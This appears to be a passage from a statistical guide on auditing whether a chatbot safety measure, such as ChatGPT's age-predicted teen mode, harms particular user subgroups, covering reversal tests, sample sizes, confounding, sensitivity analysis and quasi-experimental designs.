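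Splitting the data leaves less for choosing groups and less for estimating their effects, but *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) reports that forests of honest trees can still be more accurate than standard ones. A forest draws a new split for every tree, so each user's data helps choose groups in some trees and estimate effects in others. An auditor who wants one fixed list of rules doesn't get that benefit.

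Some methods for finding subgroups don't split the sample. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) lists several, including qualitative interaction trees, which search specifically for reversals. These methods use techniques such as pruning, cross-validation and resampling to keep the groups few and stable. This removes many false groups, but the estimates for the remaining groups still come from the same data used to pick them.

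If an auditor using honest splitting tests 25 rules on the held-out data and reports only the worst result, that choice reintroduces selection bias. Bi and colleagues make the same point about clustering, where an independent sample does not protect an analyst who chooses one comparison from many. The auditor therefore needs a test that accounts for the number of rules.

### The Gail–Simon test

Gail and Simon's 1985 test became the most widely used test for reversals. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have effects of opposite sign. Rejecting it means concluding that the treatment helps at least one group and harms at least one other.

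*Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) explains that in the simplest case, with two groups such as the users who meet a rule and everyone else, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the two estimates have opposite signs and both are statistically significant. The test's p-value is the one-sided p-value of the less significant estimate. If the measure clearly helps everyone else, the result depends only on whether the loss in the suspect group is significant.

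With k groups, the analyst divides each estimated effect by its standard error to get a standardised effect zⱼ. The test statistic is

T = min(Σ zⱼ² over groups with zⱼ > 0, Σ zⱼ² over groups with zⱼ < 0).

T is large only if there is substantial evidence on both sides. For independent groups, the p-value is

p = Σ C(k − 1, r) 2^−(k−1) P(χ²ᵣ > T),

where the sum runs from r = 1 to k − 1, C(k − 1, r) is the number of ways to choose r groups from k − 1, and χ²ᵣ is a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom.

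Gail and Simon applied the test to a trial of 1,260 women with breast cancer, who received two chemotherapy drugs either with or without tamoxifen. The outcome was the share of women alive and free of disease after three years. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, reprint the figures for four groups, defined by age and the level of progesterone receptor (PR) in the tumour.

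| Group | With tamoxifen | Without | Difference | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Under 50, PR below 10 | 59.9% | 43.6% | +16.3 | +2.07 |
| 2. 50 or over, PR below 10 | 52.6% | 63.9% | −11.3 | −1.64 |
| 3. Under 50, PR 10 or more | 65.1% | 69.8% | −4.7 | −0.76 |
| 4. 50 or over, PR 10 or more | 63.9% | 79.0% | −15.1 | −2.76 |

The only positive effect contributes 2.07² = 4.28, and the three negative effects contribute 10.9, so T = 4.28. The p-value is 0.088, so the reversal is not significant at the 5% level, even though the gain in group 1 and the loss in group 4 are each significant on their own.

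The Gail–Simon test is conservative because its null hypothesis covers so many situations. *Testing Sign Agreement* (Kim, 2026) describes the worst of them, in which one group has an enormous effect and all the others have an effect of exactly zero. The enormous effect guarantees evidence for one direction, and each zero-effect group has an even chance of adding evidence for the other. The test sets its threshold high enough for this case. That threshold is higher than necessary when most groups have clear effects in the same direction, because those groups seldom produce evidence for the opposite one.

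An auditor is likely to be in exactly that position, looking for a few harmed groups among many that gain.

### Tests that lose less power

Zhao and colleagues reduce this loss by ignoring groups whose estimated effect is in the opposite direction to the one being tested. To test whether any group gains, they calculate a one-sided p-value for each group, discard those above a threshold such as 0.5, and divide the rest by the threshold to correct for the selection. They combine the adjusted p-values with a standard method. They repeat this to test whether any group is harmed, and report the larger of the two combined p-values.

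In the breast cancer data, the conditional test keeps only group 1 when testing for gains, and doubles its one-sided p-value of 0.0202 to 0.040. When testing for losses, it keeps three groups and gives a p-value of 0.020 after correcting for that number. The overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.040. The conditional test drops groups 2, 3 and 4 from the test for gains because they lean towards loss, whereas Gail and Simon's test counts them as three more chances for a false gain.

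An older test compares only the strongest effect on each side. Its p-value is about 0.057 with the formula Kim gives for independent groups. The same data are therefore significant at the 5% level under some of the three tests but not others. An auditor who ran all three and reported the smallest p-value would again be selecting a result after seeing the data, so the auditor should choose the test beforehand.

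Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 groups to see how often each test detects a real reversal. The table gives the true effects in standard errors and the detection rates at the 5% level. "Fisher" combines the evidence from all surviving groups, while "Bonferroni" relies on the strongest one. Both tests use a threshold that adapts to the data.

| True effects | Gail–Simon | Conditional Fisher | Conditional Bonferroni |
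|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group at +4, 99 at −1 | 0.0% | 84.9% | 57.6% |
| 20 groups at +1, 80 at −1 | 3.0% | 51.8% | 16.7% |
| 50 groups at +1, 50 at −1 | 93.8% | 98.3% | 21.7% |
| 1 group at +4, 1 at −4, 98 at 0 | 12.8% | 6.1% | 60.0% |

With the signs swapped, the first row describes one badly harmed group and 99 that gain a little. The Gail–Simon test never detected the harm. But no test is best in every row, and the Fisher version does poorly when there is no effect in almost all the groups.

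The result can also depend on how finely the analyst divides people. Zhao and colleagues examined studies of school calendars that replace the long summer holiday with shorter, more frequent breaks. When they compared individual schools using their conditional Fisher test, they found strong evidence that the new calendar helped some and harmed others (p = 0.0002). When they grouped the schools into 11 districts, none of the tests showed a significant reversal. In a separate set of 48 studies of writing exercises, one study showed a significant loss on its own, but every test for a reversal gave a result that could easily be due to chance.

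These tests show that the effect is positive in some groups and negative in others, but not which groups are which. Heller and Solari use closed testing to identify them. To declare that one group loses, the analyst must reject every combined hypothesis that includes "this group does not lose". The procedure keeps the probability of assigning any group the wrong sign below 5%. On the breast cancer data, closed testing after the conditional test finds that tamoxifen helped group 1 and harmed group 4, and leaves groups 2 and 3 undecided.

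Sometimes the data are enough to establish a minimum number of groups that didn't benefit, but not to identify them. In the school calendar data, one version of Heller and Solari's procedure shows with 95% confidence that at least 3 of 56 schools gained nothing or lost, but it can't identify any of them. An auditor with this kind of result would know there was a problem but not whom to exempt.

The tests by Gail and Simon, Zhao and colleagues, and Heller and Solari were designed for groups with independent estimates, but rules usually overlap. A user who meets both "active at night" and "account under 30 days old" contributes to both estimates, so the errors in those estimates are correlated. Kim's tests allow any pattern of correlation among a fixed number of groups. The simpler test sets its threshold by the worst case for the correlations in the data. The other first uses the data to rule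 out implausible cases, then sets its threshold by the worst remaining case, with an adjustment for the risk of having ruled out the true one.

With two groups, Kim's simpler test is more powerful. With three or more, the two-step test can do better when several groups have clear effects of the same sign, as when a measure helps most users. Kim also warns that resampling the users and recalculating the statistic each time can produce too many false alarms. The same tests can detect a reversal over time. Kim used them to show that the effect of unilateral divorce laws on divorce rates changed sign in the years after the reforms. An operator could check whether a measure that helps in the first month does harm by the sixth.

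Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Tests of Treatment Effect Homogeneity for Policy-Makers*, do not need a list of groups at all. They test whether the effect falls below a chosen threshold δ for anyone, using the quantity

θ⁻ = E[(τ(X) − δ) × 1{τ(X) ≤ δ}],

where the last factor is 1 for users whose group effect is at or below the threshold and 0 for everyone else. With δ = 0 in the running example, θ⁻ = 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, which matches the 0.6 points that the operator would gain on average by exempting the harmed group.

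The analyst chooses a class of simple rules in advance, such as all trees with one or two levels of splits, and finds the rule in that class with the largest total loss. The analyst then repeats the search thousands of times, with the signs of users' deviations flipped at random each time, to see how large a loss it could find by chance. The test doesn't need honest splitting because these repeats already account for the search.

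The test stays valid if no rule in the class describes the harmed group, but it may then miss the harm. On its own, the test for harm has some power even when the harm is weak. To establish a reversal, the auditor must get significant results from both this test and the matching test for benefit. Dukes and colleagues cannot guarantee the power of that combined test when harm and benefit are both weak. Even when the result is significant, the estimated harm for the worst rule is exaggerated, so the auditor still needs data from new users to measure its size.

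### How many users it takes

Once the rule is fixed, the calculation is the same as for any comparison of two means. For an 80% chance of detecting a harm of d standard deviations in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of users in each arm who meet the rule must be

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Detecting a harm of 0.1 standard deviations, or 2 points on the wellbeing score, takes about 1,570 users per arm in the group. If the rule's support is 5%, the experiment needs about 31,400 users per arm overall.

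Testing 25 rules requires more data because the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 25, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.09. The group then needs about 3,090 users per arm and the experiment about 61,800, roughly twice as many as a test of one rule.

| Harm (standard deviations) | Support | Per arm in the group, one rule | Per arm overall, one rule | Per arm overall, 25 rules |
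|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (stricter mode) | 10% | 175 | 1,750 | 3,440 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1,570 | 15,700 | 30,900 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1,570 | 31,400 | 61,800 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,570 | 157,000 | 309,000 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 6,280 | 125,600 | 247,000 |

These figures include only held-out users. If the auditor uses half the data to find the rules, the experiment must be twice as large, so the case with 25 rules and 5% support takes about 124,000 users per arm. A service with millions of users can run an experiment that large, but a small company or a clinic probably cannot.

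Unequal arms also increase the total number of users needed. If the operator withholds the measure from only 5% of users, detecting a harm of 0.1 standard deviations with one rule at 5% support takes about 330,000 users, compared with 62,800 in equal arms. But only about 16,500 of them go without the measure, compared with 31,400, so an operator who believes the measure protects people may prefer this design.

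The auditor can reduce the sample needed by using a one-sided test, which looks only for harm and requires about 1,240 users per arm in the group instead of 1,570. Adjusting for each user's pre-experiment score helps more. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, the adjustment removes about half the variance and so roughly halves the numbers in the table.

Showing that a measure affects one group differently from other users often takes less data than showing that it harms that group. Under the stricter mode, users in the harmed group lose 6 points while everyone else gains 4, a difference of 10. Detecting that difference takes about 70 users per arm in the harmed group, and detecting the loss takes 175. With 100 users per arm in that group, an auditor could easily find a statistically significant difference without having good evidence of harm.

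A group may be harmed even when the audit finds no significant loss. With 100 users per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points either side of the estimate, so the true effect could be a serious loss even if the estimate is zero. With 1,570 users per arm, the interval extends 1.4 points either side. The auditor should report the interval to show how much harm the data can rule out.

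### Harm to a group and harm to individuals

A negative group effect shows that the measure harms the group on average, but not what share of its members are worse off, however large the experiment. An average loss of 6 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone loses 6 points, or that 6% of the group lose all 100 and nobody else is affected.

A zero effect can hide harm in the same way. If the stricter mode raised scores from 45 to 55 for half the group and lowered them from 55 to 45 for the other half, each arm would have half its scores at 45 and half at 55, exactly as if the mode had done nothing.

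When outcomes are recorded only as good or bad, Kallus's range for the share of users harmed almost never narrows to a single figure. It does so only if, within each group of users with the same recorded characteristics, everyone in at least one arm has the same outcome. But recording more about users can narrow the range.

If half the group do well in each arm and nothing else is known, the harmed share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. But say the group is half students and half workers. Among students, the proportion doing well falls from 80% to 20% with the measure, and among workers it rises from 20% to 80%. Kallus's formulas then put the harmed share between 60% and 80% for students and between 0% and 20% for workers. For the whole group, that gives a range of 30% to 50%, so knowing one extra characteristic raises the minimum harmed share from 0% to 30%.

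If the operator then exempts the students and keeps the measure for the workers, between 0% and 20% of the group may still get the option that is worse for them. Kallus shows that when each set of users gets the option that is better for it on average, nobody can ever prove from the data that the policy harms any individual.

For outcomes of this kind, Kallus's lower limit equals the size of the quantity that Dukes and colleagues test when the threshold is zero. The auditor can report an estimate of this limit as the minimum share of people harmed, but should not treat the size of the harmed group as the number of people harmed.

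### The record of subgroup claims

Clinical researchers have good reason to distrust reports that a treatment works differently in different groups. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) examined 117 such claims in the abstracts of randomised trials. The trial's own data statistically supported 46 of them. Later researchers had tried to confirm only 5 of those 46, and none of the attempts found a significant difference.

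Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, found similar weaknesses in cancer research. They reviewed 379 trials that tested 4,148 subgroup effects in total. Testing that many at the 5% level would flag about 200 differences between groups even if none were real. Only one trial corrected for the number of tests. The trials claimed 101 differences, and Sherry and colleagues rated seven as moderately credible and none as highly credible.

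One of their examples shows how such a claim can fail. The ARTIST trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiation after surgery for stomach cancer. It found no overall difference in how long patients lived without disease, but suggested that radiation might help patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. A second trial, ARTIST 2, tested this in patients like these and found no difference.

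Most of this evidence concerns any difference in effect between groups, not just reversals. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* found seven analyses in systematic reviews of medical trials with a significant difference by age, and in five of them the treatment effect had the same direction at every age. Reversals are therefore a small part of an already weak record, which gives no reliable estimate of how often they replicate.

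Five attempts at confirmation are also few, and trials are often too small to confirm a real difference. If all five claims had been true and each follow-up had had a 30% chance of detecting the difference, all five would have failed about one time in six. The cancer trials averaged 875 patients, but detecting a harm of 0.1 standard deviations in a group takes 1,570 people per arm from that group alone. Small trials produce false subgroup differences and also fail to confirm real ones, so their record is weak evidence of what an operator could establish with a million users, though it does show what happens when analysts test many groups without correction.

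Sherry and colleagues consider most subgroup findings to be at best a source of hypotheses. That is enough for an auditor, because the search is meant to produce warnings that the operator can test. The operator can also test them more easily than most medical researchers could, because it can limit enrolment to users who meet the rule. Confirming a harm of 0.1 standard deviations then takes 1,570 new users per arm instead of 31,400.

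An auditor who plans a second test can use a less strict significance threshold in the first. Suppose one of 25 rules, with 5% support, describes a group that loses 0.1 standard deviations, and the other 24 have no effect. With about 18,000 held-out users per arm, a one-sided test at the 20% level has a 90% chance of flagging the harmed group, and it will also wrongly flag about five of the others. The auditor then tests the six flagged groups on new users with a Bonferroni correction. A 90% chance of confirming the real harm requires about 3,070 users per arm in each group. The two stages together need about 36,500 users per arm and find the harmed group 81% of the time, while a single test with similar power needs 61,800.

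The saving depends on the operator running the second test. If the operator exempted all six groups after the first test, it would probably end the harm to one group but could also remove the protection from others that benefit from it.

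## When users were not assigned at random

Those sample sizes all assume that users were assigned to the measure at random. If they weren't, more data will reduce the random error in a group's estimated effect but not the bias from a hidden confounder, such as unrecorded distress. A hidden confounder that operates in only one group can make a helpful measure look harmful in that group alone.

### A reversal that isn't there

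Suppose a stricter mode adds 2 points to every user's wellbeing score, so it harms nobody. Night-time users are 10% of all users. Half of them are distressed, but the operator has no record of this. Without the mode, the distressed night-time users would score 70 and the other night-time users 90. The mode switches on for 80% of the distressed group and 20% of the other, perhaps because a classifier responds to how they write. Among daytime users, whether the mode switches on is unrelated to how they feel.

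| Night-time users | Distressed | Not distressed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mode | 80%, scoring 72 | 20%, scoring 92 | 76 |
| Without the mode | 20%, scoring 70 | 80%, scoring 90 | 86 |

Night users with the mode score 10 points lower than night users without it. Daytime users correctly show a gain of 2 points, so the estimated average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points. An auditor who ran a rule ensemble on these data would get a positive average effect and a short rule, "active at night", with a group effect of −10. If the operator then exempted night users, each of them who had the mode would lose 2 points.

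The usual checks would not reveal this bias. Half of the night users have the mode, so both arms are well represented. The propensity score estimated from recorded characteristics is 50% for every night user, so weighting by it changes nothing. Honest splitting guards against chance findings, but this bias appears in both halves of the data because distressed users make up 80% of the night users with the mode in each half. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each arm has 1,000 night users, the 95% confidence interval extends only 1.8 points either side of −10. With a million users, the interval would be narrower but still centred on the same wrong estimate.

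Distressed users score 20 points lower than the others, and their share is 60 percentage points higher in the arm with the mode, so the error is −20 × 0.6 = −12 points. The true gain is 2 points, so the estimated effect is −10. Even if the mode reached only 55% of the distressed users and 45% of the others, the estimated effect would be zero, and a larger gap would make the mode look harmful.

A hidden confounder can also conceal real harm. If 20% of distressed users and 80% of the others had the mode, the estimate would be 12 points too high, and a mode that harmed night users by 6 points would seem to help them by 6.

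Searching for harmed groups makes the bias from confounding worse. The estimate for each group is the true effect plus an error from confounding. An auditor who searches thousands of rules for the lowest estimates tends to pick groups in which that error is most negative. These groups often consist of users whose behaviour triggered the measure.

### How ChatGPT decides who gets teen protections

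ChatGPT assigns users to a stricter mode based partly on their behaviour, using an age prediction model that OpenAI began rolling out on consumer plans in January 2026. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the stricter mode by default. This mode reduces exposure to material such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and romantic role play.

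OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate teen version that now includes these protections. Age predictions change over time, so an adult using the ordinary version can be moved to the teen one. OpenAI then sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do this through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms their age, OpenAI removes the protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

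TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults, including paying subscribers, had been placed in the teen version. It suggested that new accounts, late-night users and people who ask about subjects that interest teenagers were most likely to be placed there. This is an inference from the signals OpenAI lists, and the article gave no error rates. It also quoted a user who would rather cancel their subscription than send a selfie.

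Comparing the misjudged adults with everyone else could make the teen version's protections look worse for adults than they are. Adults enter the teen version partly because they are awake at night or have just opened an account, and either could coincide with a difficult time in their lives.

Adults leaving the restricted group can have the opposite effect, because those harmed most by the restrictions have the strongest reason to verify their age. Suppose the system misjudges 1,000 adults, of whom 400 lose 6 points from the protections and 600 lose nothing. The average loss is 2.4 points. If 300 of the 400 verify their age and leave, the average loss among the remaining 700 is under 0.9 points. Adults who cancel their accounts may have no later score. Since these errors can go in opposite directions, the auditor can't tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the harm.

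Comparing all protected users with all unprotected users is no better, because the auditor would have to adjust for age, and OpenAI doesn't know everyone's true age.

Even a fair comparison would measure only the combined effect of all the changes. ChatGPT for Teens introduces study tools, homework reminders, break reminders and a ban on romantic language at the same time, and teen accounts have no ads. If a group did worse, an auditor could not tell which of these was responsible.

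An operator has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can save the classifier's score at the time of each decision. If the score alone determines who gets the protections, no hidden confounder can remain among users with identical scores. But those users are also all in the same arm, so there is nobody to compare them with. The operator can still use the saved scores to compare users just above the cutoff with users just below it.

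### Air pollution and deaths in Medicare

The rule ensemble study that deals most directly with hidden confounding is about air pollution, and appeared in an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' paper on the Causal Rule Ensemble. They used New England records from 2000 to 2006 from Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The "treatment" was living with an average of more than 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air in 2000 and 2001. The outcome was death within the next five years, so a positive effect is a harm.

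Nobody had assigned people to polluted places at random, so the study used 110,911 matched pairs, each with one person who had breathed the dirtier air and one who had not. Both people in a pair had the same sex, age band, race and eligibility for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes. The exposed and unexposed groups were also similar on ten characteristics of the places where people lived, such as income, smoking and education. Lee and colleagues searched for rules in about a quarter of the pairs and estimated effects in the rest.

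They ran the analysis first with the four personal characteristics, then added eight characteristics of people's ZIP codes. The coefficients below are in percentage points. The baseline is the effect on people who meet none of the rules. For people who meet a rule, its coefficient is added to the baseline.

| | Personal characteristics | With ZIP code characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +7.0 | +7.7 |
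| Not white | −0.8 (not significant) | |
| Aged 65 to 75 | −1.2 (not significant) | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Aged 65 to 80 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Aged 65 to 85 and not eligible for Medicaid | −3.3 | −3.1 |
| Area under 10% Hispanic, over 30% without a high school diploma | | −1.9 (not significant) |
| The same, with below-average population density | | −4.5 |

In the first analysis, the baseline group is white people over 85 and white people aged 81 to 85 who are eligible for Medicaid. Dirtier air raised their risk of dying within five years by an estimated 7 percentage points. Younger and better-off people seemed less vulnerable. For a white man of 70 who is not eligible for Medicaid, Lee and colleagues add up the terms and get 7.0 − 1.2 − 2.7 − 3.3 = −0.2, or almost no effect.

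In the second analysis, the baseline and all five coefficients add up to −5.4 for a 70-year-old who is not eligible for Medicaid and lives in a sparsely populated area that meets the last two rules. Taken literally, the model implies that dirtier air causes deaths in the baseline group but prevents about five deaths per hundred people like this 70-year-old.

This apparent reversal is very hard to believe. Perhaps the cleaner rural areas differed from the more polluted ones in some way nobody recorded, such as how far people lived from a hospital. Two of the five coefficients in the sum are also statistically insignificant, and the effects of the rules may not be additive for people who meet all of them. Readers can dismiss the result because they know something about air pollution, but an auditor who found the same pattern for a chatbot's stricter mode would have no comparable knowledge of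 the mode's effects.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Lee and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis to ask how strong an unrecorded characteristic would have to be to change their conclusions. The analysis starts from each person's propensity score, e(x), estimated from recorded characteristics, and converts it to odds, e(x) / (1 − e(x)). A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1, and an 80% chance to odds of 4.

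Now let e* be the person's true chance of treatment, which may also depend on something unrecorded. The sensitivity parameter Λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the largest factor by which the estimated and true odds may differ, in either direction:

1/Λ ≤ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ÷ [e* / (1 − e*)] ≤ Λ.

At Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounder and the estimated scores are right. At Λ = 2, someone with an estimated chance of 50% could have had a true chance between 33% and 67%.

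For a chosen Λ, the analyst computes the lowest and highest values each coefficient could take across all permitted sets of true odds, then repeats this on many random resamples of the data. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest values to the 97.5th percentile of the highest. If the hidden confounding is no stronger than Λ, the interval will contain the true coefficient at least 95% of the time. The analyst then raises Λ until the interval includes zero.

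These are the intervals from the second analysis, in percentage points, for the baseline and the three coefficients that were significant to begin with.

| | Λ = 1.01 | Λ = 1.02 | Λ = 1.03 | Λ = 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.4 to 10.0 | 4.5 to 11.0 | 3.5 to 12.1 | 2.4 to 13.0 |
| Aged 65 to 80 | −5.1 to −0.3 | −6.0 to 0.4 | −6.9 to 1.4 | −7.7 to 2.3 |
| Aged 65 to 85, no Medicaid | −5.4 to −0.9 | −6.2 to 0.0 | −7.1 to 0.9 | −7.8 to 1.7 |
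| Area rule with low density | −7.2 to −1.7 | −8.0 to −1.1 | −8.5 to −0.4 | −9.1 to 0.2 |

At Λ = 1.04, every difference between groups could be zero. That is a tiny amount of confounding, since someone with an estimated 50% chance of living in dirtier air would really have a chance between 49% and 51%. The harm to the baseline group was still significant at this level and at 1.05, the highest value Lee and colleagues report. But its lower limit fell by about one point with each step, so it would probably reach zero around 1.07.

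This calculation is a worst case. It allows the hidden characteristic to be as closely related to who died as the data permit, and to bias the results in one direction inside a group and in the other direction outside it. A real confounder would not fit these conditions so closely and would need to be stronger to have the same effect. Still, the matching is unlikely to have captured everyone's chances to within one percentage point, so the group differences are best treated as unproven.

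A larger Λ is more reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the harm is real either. In the example of the night-time users, if every user scored exactly the figures in the table, the false harm of 10 points would disappear only once Λ reached about 3.3. An auditor might well decide that no hidden characteristic could shift the odds of getting the stricter mode that much, and report the harm. But the hidden characteristic in this example shifts them by a factor of 4, since everyone's estimated chance of getting the stricter mode is 50%, while the true chances are 80% and 20%.

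To judge how strong an unrecorded characteristic might be, the auditor can leave a recorded one out of the propensity model and see how much the estimates change. If dropping account age moves many users' odds of receiving the safety measure by a factor of 1.5, then an unrecorded characteristic of similar importance could easily overturn a result that fails at 1.04. The software supports this sensitivity analysis only for estimators that weight people by their propensity scores, because Lee and colleagues developed it for those estimators and left a more general version to future work.

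### Checking observational estimates against experiments

Online platforms can measure the error from non-random assignment by running an experiment and then analysing part of it as if users had not been randomised. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer did this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook in *Close Enough?* (2022). Each experiment had a randomly assigned control group whose members could not see the ad. In the other group, some users saw the ad and some didn't, depending on whether they visited Facebook and whether the ad won the automated auction for a place on their screen.

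Gordon and colleagues set the control group aside and compared users who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including users' interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how they would respond. They used two methods, stratified propensity score matching, which compares users with similar propensity scores, and double machine learning, a relative of augmented inverse probability weighting. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which ads raised the rate of each action among users who saw them.

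| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and other final steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the truth than a raw comparison in about four out of five cases, but its estimates were still several times too high. The difference from the experiment was statistically significant for about three quarters of the results.

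Some estimates even had the wrong sign. Gordon and colleagues sorted the results for final steps such as purchases into ten bands by the lift measured in the experiments. In the fifth band, the experiments showed a median rise of 3.7%, while double machine learning showed a median fall of 6.9%. So for at least half of the ads in that band, an analyst without the experiment would have concluded that a mildly effective ad reduced purchases. These are errors in average effects, and errors in the effects on small groups could be larger.

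Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical methods. Facebook does not keep a full record of the information its systems had at each auction, and the researchers doubt that there is a business case for storing it. Likewise, an operator whose classifier switches on a safety measure probably can't reconstruct the classifier's score and inputs later unless it saves them at the time.

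Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, got a more encouraging result, also on Facebook. They measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' posts of a link for a small random fraction of user-link pairs. Seeing the post made users 6.8 times as likely to share the link. A raw comparison without random assignment gave 28.5 times, which is too high because friends tend to like the same things.

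| Characteristics used in the adjustment | Estimate | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | About 22 times | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 times | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 29% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times | Under 10% |

The last estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. One well-chosen record of past behaviour accounted for most of the improvement, and age and gender contributed very little. For an audit of a stricter mode, the equivalent would be each user's wellbeing score from before the mode was switched on. But Gordon and colleagues also had records of past purchases and still got poor results, so an auditor can't assume such a record will be enough.

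Eckles and Bakshy also checked how well the adjustment worked in different groups, the check most relevant to an audit for reversals. They divided the websites into fifths by how often people had shared links to them before the study. The adjustment removed much of the error for the most popular sites. For the least popular fifth, every version of it left a similar, substantial error because there was hardly any past sharing to adjust for. An analyst who relied on the adjusted figures could have reported a difference between popular and obscure websites that was partly due to the remaining error.

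The same thing could happen with new accounts. An operator knows a lot about people who have used its chatbot for two years and almost nothing about people who joined last week, so the adjustment would work well for old accounts and badly for new ones. The leftover error could show up as a rule such as "account under 30 days old".

How far these results carry over to safety measures depends on what triggers the measure. Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, so seeing an ad is closely tied to the outcome. Age prediction selects users who seem young rather than distressed, so the error may be smaller. A mode that switches on when a user sounds desperate would be much more like the ads. Measures that users choose for themselves raise a similar problem, because people who change a setting differ from people who leave it alone. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*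 (2021) examined this problem by comparing experiments with observational studies of such choices, including one on personalised ads.

Eckles and Bakshy are unconvinced by some smaller comparisons that seemed to show that adjustment works well. In two studies, with 445 and 202 students, researchers randomly assigned some students to choose between a maths and a vocabulary exercise and others to have the exercise chosen by lot. The adjusted estimates agreed with the experimental ones. But in the larger study, the unadjusted estimates also agreed with them, within the margin of error, so that study did not show that there was any error for the adjustment to remove.

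Medical researchers have developed ways to compare observational studies with randomised trials group by group. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) reviews this work, including methods that automatically find the groups of patients for whom the two disagree. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (2024) presents a test of this kind. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a suspicious rule describes harmed users or just users for whom the observational data are misleading. But the trial must include enough people like those in the suspicious group, so the operator still needs to assign some users at random.

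### Designs that reduce the need for random assignment

Dominici and colleagues advise researchers whose data lack the important confounders to give up, find better data, or find another way to identify the effect. Operators have several other ways, because they control when and how a measure starts. Each design estimates the effect for only some users, which matters a great deal when the question is about a small group.

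**Staggered rollout.** Operators often launch a measure in stages, and users who are still waiting can serve as the comparison group. If the operator randomizes the order, this is a true experiment that ends when the last users get the measure. It can measure effects on every group of users in the rollout, but only effects that appear quickly. With ten batches starting a week apart, the last batch gets the measure nine weeks after the first. An effect that takes nine weeks to develop could be measured only by comparing those two batches, and one that takes six months could not be measured at all.

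In practice, companies usually don't choose at random who gets a safety measure first. OpenAI planned to start age prediction in the European Union some weeks later than elsewhere, to allow for regional requirements. The teen version came out in August and also spread gradually; TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reported six days after the launch that availability was still expanding. Users in France and Canada differ in many ways besides when they got the protections, so an auditor could not simply compare their scores.

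An auditor who has scores from before the measure can use **difference-in-differences**, which compares how much each arm's average changed. In the example of the night-time users, those who got the stricter mode would have averaged 74 before the measure and 76 after it, while those who didn't would have averaged 86 both times. The first arm rose by 2 points and the second didn't change, so the estimate is +2, which is the true effect. The false harm disappears because the 12-point gap between the arms existed before the measure.

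This works only if the two arms would have changed by the same amount without the measure. Suppose the distressed users would have dropped by 5 points anyway. They make up 80% of the arm with the mode and 20% of the other, so the arm with the mode would have fallen by 3 points more. The estimate becomes 2 − 3 = −1, which is again a false reversal. This is quite likely when the classifier responds to changes in behaviour. Someone who is already getting worse may start using a chatbot at three in the morning, which then triggers the mode.

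The auditor can look for such trends in the months before the mode switched on. If the arms were already diverging, the estimate is suspect. The auditor has to check each rule separately, because two arms can move in parallel overall while they diverge among night users. The estimate describes the users who got the measure, and it leaves out anyone without an earlier score, including most new accounts and the harmed group in the running example.

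**Comparison around a cutoff.** If a measure switches on above a certain classifier score, users just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike. A sudden jump in wellbeing at the cutoff is good evidence that the measure has an effect, provided that nothing else changes there and users can't control which side they fall on. For age prediction, this comparison would estimate the effect on people whose age is hard for the model to predict, but not on users it confidently predicts are 14.

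The design also needs many users, because most are far from the cutoff. Suppose 2% of users are close enough and 10% of those meet the rule. Detecting a loss of 6 points takes 175 such users per arm, or 350 in all, so the service would need at least 175,000 users. For a loss of 2 points, it would need nearly 1.6 million. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because the analyst must also allow for any steady trend in wellbeing as the classifier score rises.

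Some adults verify their age and leave the teen version. The auditor should still count them in the group where their original score put them. If 30% of the adults above the cutoff leave at once and the group as a whole scores 4.2 points lower, the average loss among those who stay is 4.2 / 0.7 = 6 points. This assumes that the protections had no effect on those who left, which would be false if being mistaken for a child and asked for a selfie upset them.

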